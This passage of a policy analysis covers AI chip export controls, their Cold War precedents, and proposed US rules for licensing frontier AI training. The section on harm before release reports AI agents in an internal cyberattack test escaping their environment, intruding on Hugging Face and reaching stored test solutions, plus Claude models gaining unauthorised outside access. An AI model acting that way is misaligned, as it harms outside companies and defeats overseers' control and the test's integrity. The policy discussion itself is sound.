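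A regulator could make a stated level of security a condition of a licence to send weights abroad, and test it before the transfer.

### Signs of failing enforcement

Outsiders cannot see BIS's intelligence or a developer's security logs, but some warning signs are public:

- Trade records disagree, as they do for servers between Malaysia and China. A gap that keeps growing after the November 2026 rule would suggest that smugglers have adapted.
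- Black-market prices fall towards the manufacturer's price while demand stays high. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to two times the original price, so smuggling still appears to cost something.
- Investigators find schemes late. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to October 2023, about two and a half years before they announced charges.
- Journalists and researchers find large diversions before officials do. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found signs of diverted chips in just six months of public government records.
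- BIS counts its inspections without saying how many buyers failed them. A rising number of checks means little if inspectors are looking at dummy servers.
- Applications stay pending past 90 days while the published average looks healthy. A 2025 law that requires yearly licensing reports to Congress may make this easier to spot.
- A developer refuses independent security tests, or reports a break-in only after someone else has revealed it.
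- A foreign model turns up whose weights closely match those of an unreleased American one. A thief who runs the stolen model privately would leave no such trace.

The number of prosecutions is harder to interpret, because it can rise when smuggling grows or when investigators get better at finding it.

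## Whether export controls have worked, and what they cost

An export control can deny a rival an item, delay the rival in getting or making it, or make it more expensive. It can also give the controlling government time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before a rival has a model that can exploit them. The same control can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another. If a Chinese company pays a smuggler twice the normal price for a chip, the control has raised the company's costs without denying it the chip.

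Measuring any of these effects requires estimating what would have happened without the control. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started making comparable ones, so a similar lag today does not prove that the 2022 chip controls caused it. Data on China are also incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese AI computing are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

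### How CoCom worked

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 report for Congress, describes CoCom as having no treaty and no power to punish its members, who numbered 15 by 1953. Members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which included jet engines and computers. They embargoed the most sensitive industrial goods, limited the quantities of others and monitored how buyers used the rest.

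A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could take the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to approve the sale, so any one government could block an ally's export.

CoCom members disagreed about how much trade to give up. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. At first Washington could use its aid as leverage. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. US exporters received 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978, even though the United States had a reputation as the strictest member.

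In 1987 a National Academies expert panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel found that CoCom's weakest point was exports to non-member countries, from which goods could reach the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, also conclude that CoCom largely worked, despite extensive smuggling. However, they show that Soviet planning made the shortage of computers worse. A truck factory, military plants and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM machine. The embargo therefore does not fully explain the Soviet lag in computing.

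### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure began in April 1981, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines to the Soviet Union for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, each machine weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape ship propellers up to nine metres across. Toshiba told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model that CoCom allowed. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which had two installed by December 1983.

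Western governments learned of the sale only after an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom in 1985. The Pentagon said the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter and that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. That is more than 57 times what the Soviet Union paid. How much the machines contributed is uncertain, though, because the Soviet navy had begun building quieter submarines before the machines arrived.

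In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg subsidiary for three years, and Japan made its enforcement much stricter. But American law could not have prevented the sale because, as a speaker at the Heritage Foundation pointed out, only Japanese law applied to Toshiba before the machines left Japan. The foreign direct product rule has since extended American jurisdiction, but not to foreign products that have no connection to American technology.

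### From one veto to another

CoCom closed in March 1994. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments agreed on its successor in December 1995, and Russia joined. Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides on its own exports, so none can veto another's sale, but all 42 must agree before the group adds an item to its common list. CoCom also required unanimity for new controls, but its main adversary, the Soviet Union, had no vote.

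CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says that adding a technology to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list can take up to three years. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and removing Russia would require Russia's consent. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked new controls that most other members wanted.

Those members have responded by adopting similar controls separately. In 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and others introduced or expanded national controls on quantum computers, semiconductors or the equipment that makes them. In September the United States created a licence exception for countries with comparable controls, as Fortnam (2024) reported in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*. A year later, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate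 export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the European Commission expanded the European Union's control list to cover technologies on which Russia had blocked multilateral controls, including chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits.

Parallel national controls avoid Russia's veto, but each government can also weaken its own controls without asking the others. Smaller differences between countries matter too, because goods move freely inside the European Union. An exporter could send an item from a strict member state to a lenient one and ship it abroad from there. The Commission wanted a single control list partly to prevent this.

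### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment

Export controls can work better when only a few countries host the suppliers. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, and ASML has still not delivered one there. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of other chipmaking equipment, but Chinese factories could still buy some substitutes from Japan and the Netherlands. In early 2023 those two governments agreed to add their own controls. Japan's, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect that July. Dutch controls on the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older generation of lithography equipment, followed in September.

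The months between the American rule and the allied ones gave Chinese factories time to stockpile equipment. ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, though much of this was for older models that were still legal to export. SMIC also used deep ultraviolet machines to make 7-nanometre chips, one of which appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023.

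But SMIC has since struggled to go much further. Epoch AI expects it won't print circuits denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could produce the necessary light but had not made a working chip.

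The blocked sale of an ASML machine to SMIC is the best evidence that an export control can cause delay. SMIC was behind before 2019, but the machine it had ordered would have helped it catch up, and no other supplier could replace ASML.

### China's supply of AI chips

Epoch AI compares the two countries' leading AI chip designers. Its figures for 2026 are estimates.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
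|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 made | 4.5 million sold |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit speed of a leading chip (quadrillion operations per second) | 2 (Ascend 950DT) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of the same chip (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, for which Huawei has depended on foreign supplies. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found memory from South Korean companies and processor dies from TSMC. Huawei was thus able to get foreign parts despite the controls, but it also needed them.

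Before the controls, China bought around a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre products. A rough calculation shows what that share would mean today:

23 million × 0.2 = 4.6 million H100-equivalents

That is about five times Huawei's expected output for 2026. The calculation assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand, which nobody can verify. American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, compared with about $67 billion for Chinese companies, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. This difference in spending may partly explain the gap in computing power, but Chinese companies may also have spent less because they could not buy the chips they wanted.

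Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The shares are also uncertain. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official Chinese figure for June 2025 equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about two million by the end of that year.

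China also has fewer very large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Chinese developers have said they are short of computing power. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was chip bans and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' needs took most of his team's resources, while American rivals could devote far more computing power to research.

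Other Chinese companies are more optimistic. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Huawei wants to sell its chips and developers want permission to buy better ones, so both have reasons to exaggerate. DeepSeek's report is harder to dismiss because a company gains little by publishing its product's weaknesses.

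By 2026 Beijing was also causing some of the shortage by discouraging or blocking purchases of licensed Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Nvidia's absence, to which the US and Chinese governments both contributed, helped Huawei do this.

### Two readings of DeepSeek

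DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, about a tenth of the number in a cluster Amazon announced in 2023. After R1's success in January 2025, opponents of export controls concluded that the restrictions had failed and pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

Supporters of the controls drew a different conclusion. Dario Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly what he would have expected from the industry's steady gains in efficiency. The H800 was legal to export until late 2023, so the model showed the weakness of the original rule more than its replacement's. DeepSeek also reportedly had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. Efficiency alone does not remove the advantage of having more chips, because a company with more can use the same methods to train a better model.

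DeepSeek produced a near-frontier model in China despite the controls. That does not show the controls had no effect, because nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited access to chips. There is also no good evidence that the shortage of chips made DeepSeek more efficient, since American developers were cutting their costs at the same time.

### What controls cost the sellers

Even in the CoCom era, export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate cited in IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*.

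Commercial satellites are the usual cautionary example of such losses. After two American manufacturers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999. The stricter rules applied even to sales to allies. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them. By one widely quoted industry estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% before 1999 to 50% by 2008. By another, the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

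The second estimate begins four years before the rule changed, so it includes losses the rule cannot have caused. Satellite orders also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, just as European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies blamed the munitions rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years. The companies stood to gain from looser rules, but even their figure is too small to explain the whole decline. At the end of 2012, Congress passed a law allowing most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's list.

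*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a broader study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, examined American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market when the government announced the controls, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their revenue and profits then declined, and they did not quickly find replacement customers elsewhere. The $130 billion reflects the losses investors expected, rather than actual lost sales.

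Nvidia has absorbed its losses more easily. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, Geopolitechs reports, yet its revenue from data-centre processors was still 50% higher than a year earlier. The common argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for research is weak while other customers are buying so much, but it would become stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

### Retaliation

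According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment controls, China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two other metals used in chips. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago car factory.

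China imposed its April controls in response to tariffs. It announced the next round in October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. In that round, China claimed control over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. In November the two governments suspended the BIS extension and China's October controls.

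Retaliation can therefore weaken a control as well as add to its cost. The Soviet Union had little that CoCom's members could not buy elsewhere, whereas China can shut American factories by withholding supplies. But the two countries depend on each other, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

### Allies after June 2026

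The order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 harmed friendly countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that it will encourage them to seek AI that Washington cannot switch off. The European Commission had just announced a package of measures on technological independence, including a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock planned a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Projects of this size take months to prepare, so the order probably did not prompt them, but it gave their supporters a good argument for pursuing them.

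Commercial rivals also saw an opportunity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both as responses to the order, but a developer cannot train a model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing.

Few allies can become fully independent. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. They advise smaller countries to run models on their own hardware, negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Those reserve models would be mostly Chinese, though nobody has yet measured how many customers have switched because of the order.

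### What the evidence supports for chips

The case for chip controls depends on how much computing power China can get without American chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes that year would raise it to only about 11%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. Supporters also doubt that such sales would keep Chinese customers loyal. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing will create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does, and Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 fits that prediction.

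Among critics of the controls, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that the restrictions may have helped narrow it by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and recommends putting more effort into monitoring and securing the systems people use. The critics' best point is that some dangers arise once a model reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of who is ahead. If a few thousand chips are enough to train a model that can attack a hospital, it does little good for a rival to have 25 times as many.

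The evidence suggests that controls on chips and equipment have limited China's computing power and delayed its most advanced chipmaking. They have not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models with chips they bought legally, smuggled, rented or made at home. Chinese models trail the leading ones by months, but it is unknown how much the controls have held them back, or whether the lag would have been longer or shorter without them.

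Beijing was subsidising China's chip industry long before 2022, so the claim that export controls created it is also too strong. The controls probably did speed up the switch to Huawei by guaranteeing it customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia.

### What could carry over to weights

Export controls on model weights have no comparable record. BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, its control on those weights. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days and cut off online access to models whose weights stayed with Anthropic.

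Chip controls have had an effect mainly because each chip adds only a little computing power and buyers need more every year. Even after hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in, China was still short of them. A control that stops half of all chip shipments can therefore be about half as effective as one that stops them all. This does not hold for model weights, because a single smuggled copy gives the buyer the whole model, so a control that stops nine out of ten attempts may achieve almost nothing.

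Supplier cooperation would also be harder for model weights. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments could together restrict the best chipmaking equipment because China did not make it, but China is a leading supplier of model weights. An agreement among American allies would leave Chinese weights available, and an agreement that included China would face the same difficulty as Wassenaar does with Russia.

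The costs of export controls carry over to frontier AI more easily than the benefits. The satellite industry lost sales to foreign competitors that offered similar products, and closed American models already have such competitors. The loss of trust may also be greater than for chips if customers use a model online, because they can lose access within an evening when the rules change, whereas chips they already have keep working.

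Delay is the benefit of export controls that could carry over to frontier AI. If a licence requirement kept a new model's weights from a hostile government for six months, and no comparable model appeared elsewhere in that time, defenders would gain six months to prepare. Officials could estimate the delay by recording when users without licensed access first obtained a model with the same dangerous abilities. They would overestimate it if someone had secretly stolen the weights earlier.

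## Extending the model to training inside the country

An export control can delay a foreign government only if someone tries to send that government the controlled item. A company that trains a dangerous model in Ohio and uses it there, with American staff, needs no export license. Hiring foreign engineers would change little, because BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the control list's entry for model weights, in November 2026. If the danger arises during training or testing, the law has to impose a duty at that stage.

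### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. The models ran as AI agents, which can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agents got out of the test environment, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached stored solutions to the test.

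The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that the agents were loose on the internet for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. In each, a vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access.

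Export law did not require OpenAI to ask anyone's permission before the test, because the weights stayed on its own computers and no customer had received the unreleased model.

People disagree about whether the models escaped human control. OpenAI had told them to pursue advanced attacks, and in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute describes a system that did what its developer directed. But OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face, which suffered a real intrusion before any customer had access to the stronger model.

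### What a domestic rule can borrow

Much of export control law could also work for training inside the country. A statute could define certain training runs by a technical parameter and require developers to notify officials or get a licence before they begin. It could match the depth of review to the risk, exempt minor cases and let officials name a dangerous model that the parameter missed. American law already regulates some export-controlled items domestically. A laboratory must register with the government before it holds the anthrax bacterium, and a company needs a licence to possess enriched uranium, even if the item will not leave the country.

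The border is harder to replace. Customs officers can search a shipment there without a warrant, but inspectors generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to enter a private data centre. A shipment also leaves at a definite moment, while a training run can last for months, stop, restart and continue as fine-tuning, so the drafter has to choose when the duty applies.

Export officials can block the sale of a chip to China while allowing its sale to Germany, without deciding whether the chip itself is dangerous. Regulators of domestic training would have no foreign recipient to assess, so they would have to judge the model and the developer's precautions.

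Finally, courts and Congress give the executive unusual freedom in foreign affairs. A domestic agency would normally lack the exemptions ECRA gives BIS, so it would have to publish a draft, answer comments and defend its reasons in court. Rasser notes that the major questions doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. An agency that tried to license training under an old statute would face the same argument, so Congress would need to authorise the system clearly.

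### Existing rules mostly require reports

The table compares five rules that apply, or once applied, to frontier developers without any export.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Timing | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, repealed in 2025) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | From the planning stage | No |
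| EU AI Act | A presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | No |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
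| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Register, publish a safety framework and report incidents | In force from 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| June 2026 executive order | A classified test of hacking ability | Give the government early access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No, and taking part is voluntary |

Lieu's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a measure on oversight, transparency and accountability.

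The European rule covers the most models. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, exceeds the European threshold but not the American ones. The European rule also comes closest to applying in advance, because a developer often knows from its computing budget that a run will cross the threshold. The Commission can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval.

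California requires large developers to send summaries to the state describing the risks of using their models internally. But a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). His own order of 2 June 2026 followed concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. An early draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. Technology companies wanted 14 days, and the final order set the period at 30.

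Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models the process covers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The benchmark measures danger more directly than training compute does, but developers cannot check whether their models meet a classified threshold. It also leaves out other dangers, such as help with growing a pathogen.

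*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". National Law Review says the clause covers developing models as well as distributing them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department instead used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

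A White House official said that agencies had finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but the government had not published it when Lieu's office wrote about it on 6 August. Participation might have given officials more information about OpenAI's unreleased model. But the 30-day window comes before a release to outside partners, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

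### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order such models shut down. The posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), so the attack did not prompt the first draft.

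The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model or cut off its users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company that defied the order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

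The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. At $2 per Nvidia H100 chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price fell to $1, it would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper, even though better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The Secretary could correct for this when updating the definitions each year, as the bill would require.

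The bill's text leaves unclear whether it covers the attack that its sponsors cite. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* observes that the attack began in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the attack was no longer part of a test once it reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment.

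The bill also applies only to an operator that offers the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means one particular model, no model could meet the revenue test in the year of its release. Unreleased models would fall outside the bill.

The bill is not law. On 26 November it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

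### Bills that reach development itself

A law that regulates only release can recreate the gap in export control. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, for example, defines deploying a system as giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A duty tied to that definition would not cover a developer's private tests.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they had filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years.

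The company must file the statement before it acts, but the filing is not a licence. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the filing provision gives officials no power to refuse it. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, about 1% of the average daily spending of the smallest developer that meets the $1 billion test.

The bill's emergency power is much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for the order and state the conditions for ending it. Lutnick published neither for his June order against Anthropic. The bill would also require developers to report loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours,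 with no general exclusion for tests. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack if the model involved had exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

One clause would make the bill less effective over time by letting officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it. They would still have to consider improvements in algorithms when setting it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes something closer to a licence. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to enter secured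 systems without authorisation. A developer can count the operations used in training, but it could not easily tell whether a model met these criteria.

On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, or even on whether it should override state laws.

### A specimen rule

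A short rule for frontier training could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. Parameter. This rule covers any model whose training totals 10²⁶ operations or more, including operations that others used to train a model it starts from.
2. Notice. A developer must notify the agency 60 days before starting a run that it expects to produce a covered model, and must describe its security and planned tests. The agency may object within that time only if these are inadequate.
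3. Licence. A developer needs a licence before it releases a covered model, uses it for ordinary work or connects it, even partly trained, to a computer outside an isolated test system.
4. Review test. The agency must grant the licence unless testing shows that the developer cannot control the model, or that the model would substantially add to an attacker's existing ability to kill many people or disable critical services. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers must first try to remove the safeguards.
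5. Deadline. The agency must decide within 30 days, and may take 30 more if it gives written reasons. If it misses the deadline, the licence takes effect.
6. Exception. Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply to further training of a published model that uses fewer than 10²⁵ operations.
7. Catch-all. A developer that finds a danger described in paragraph 4 in any other model must report it and obtain a licence before release. The agency may also require a licence for a named model by a written order that states its evidence and what would end the requirement. A court may review the order.
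8. Revision. The agency must review the numbers every year and may raise or lower them after public comment. They lapse after three years unless it renews them.

The rule requires notice before training and a licence afterwards because nobody can test a model before it exists. Paragraph 3 applies to internal tests as well as releases. Lieu's office says OpenAI's test environment had limited internet access so that the models could download software tools. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed a licence for that connection if the model was above the threshold. The rule would do less about the vendor's mistake in Anthropic's tests, which only a check that the tests were isolated could have found.

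### Three cases

The table shows how the rule applies to a new closed model, an open model that someone fine-tunes for hacking, and a small model trained partly on a large model's unpublished answers.

| Case | Operations counted | Notice before training? | Licence before use or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New closed model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
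| Published model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuned with another 10²³ | About 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No, because of the exception | Only under the catch-all |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, including answers from a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | Only under the catch-all |

Training the closed model on 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 175 days. With 60 days' notice, the agency would have nearly eight months to prepare before training finished. A developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The agency would then have to rely on the catch-all, which depends on the developer's own tests or a tip from someone else.

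The fine-tuning would cost about $140,000 in computing, and the exception would allow up to about $14 million. Lowering that limit would not solve the problem, since researchers stripped Llama 2 Chat of its safety training for $200. A limit low enough to cover their work would require nearly everyone who adapts an open model to get a licence. The agency's best chance to intervene is therefore before an American developer first publishes the weights. It has no such chance with a Chinese model like Kimi K3, which anyone in the United States can download and fine-tune.

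The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and later changes, but leaves unclear whether a small company that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model becomes a frontier developer and must publish a safety report.

The distilled model reaches only about a sixteenth of the threshold, because the specimen rule ignores the operations that trained its teacher. A drafter could copy ECCN 4E091's 10% rule, which would count those operations if enough of the training used the teacher's unpublished answers. But this would require licences for many harmless products, because developers routinely distil large models into cheaper ones for phones and offices.

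The agency can make a large model's licence conditional on tests of every smaller model its developer distils from it. But an outsider can also distil the large model by collecting its answers through a thousand ordinary accounts, and the rule will miss the resulting model until someone tests it.

### Whether to license training

The specimen rule does not require a licence to train a model. The argument for requiring one is that a finished model is already a hazard if its developer cannot protect it, because a foreign government can steal the weights before officials decide whether to license their release. With a training licence, officials could make a developer improve its security before training begins. Relatively few companies would need a licence, and none of them could pay for the damage after a catastrophe.

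Established developers could benefit from such a system, since they can afford compliance staff and have a reason to lobby for rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. The cost of applying is probably a minor barrier, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million in computing and a $2 million application would add less than 2%. Congress can also vary the duties by developer size. The FRONTIER Act requires outside safety assessments only of developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

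Influence over the regulator is a more serious problem. To limit it, Rasser proposes fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, limits on moving to industry jobs, several competing evaluators and public funding instead of industry fees. He argues that the present system is more open to capture, because the June shutdown followed a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. That episode shows that informal control can favour insiders, but they could keep trying to influence a permanent agency for as long as it existed. Licence conditions that require monitoring would also favour closed developers over open ones, who cannot monitor their users.

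Officials deciding whether to allow a training run would have little evidence beyond its planned size, which is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability. They could approve everything or refuse on a guess. Moving the licence to the end of training largely solves this problem, but the developer of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model would by then have spent about $170 million on computing and would fight hard against a refusal. A licence to train is easier to justify if officials judge only the developer's security, which they can inspect in advance.

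A regulator can also make mistakes even with good evidence. Thierer warns that companies may meet the government's minimum and stop competing to be safer, creating "a false baseline of safety". Reason adds that years of approvals and paperwork held back the American commercial drone industry. Wrongly delaying a model can also leave defenders without a tool for fixing software flaws. But a delay is easier to undo than the publication of a model's weights, which a developer cannot recall.

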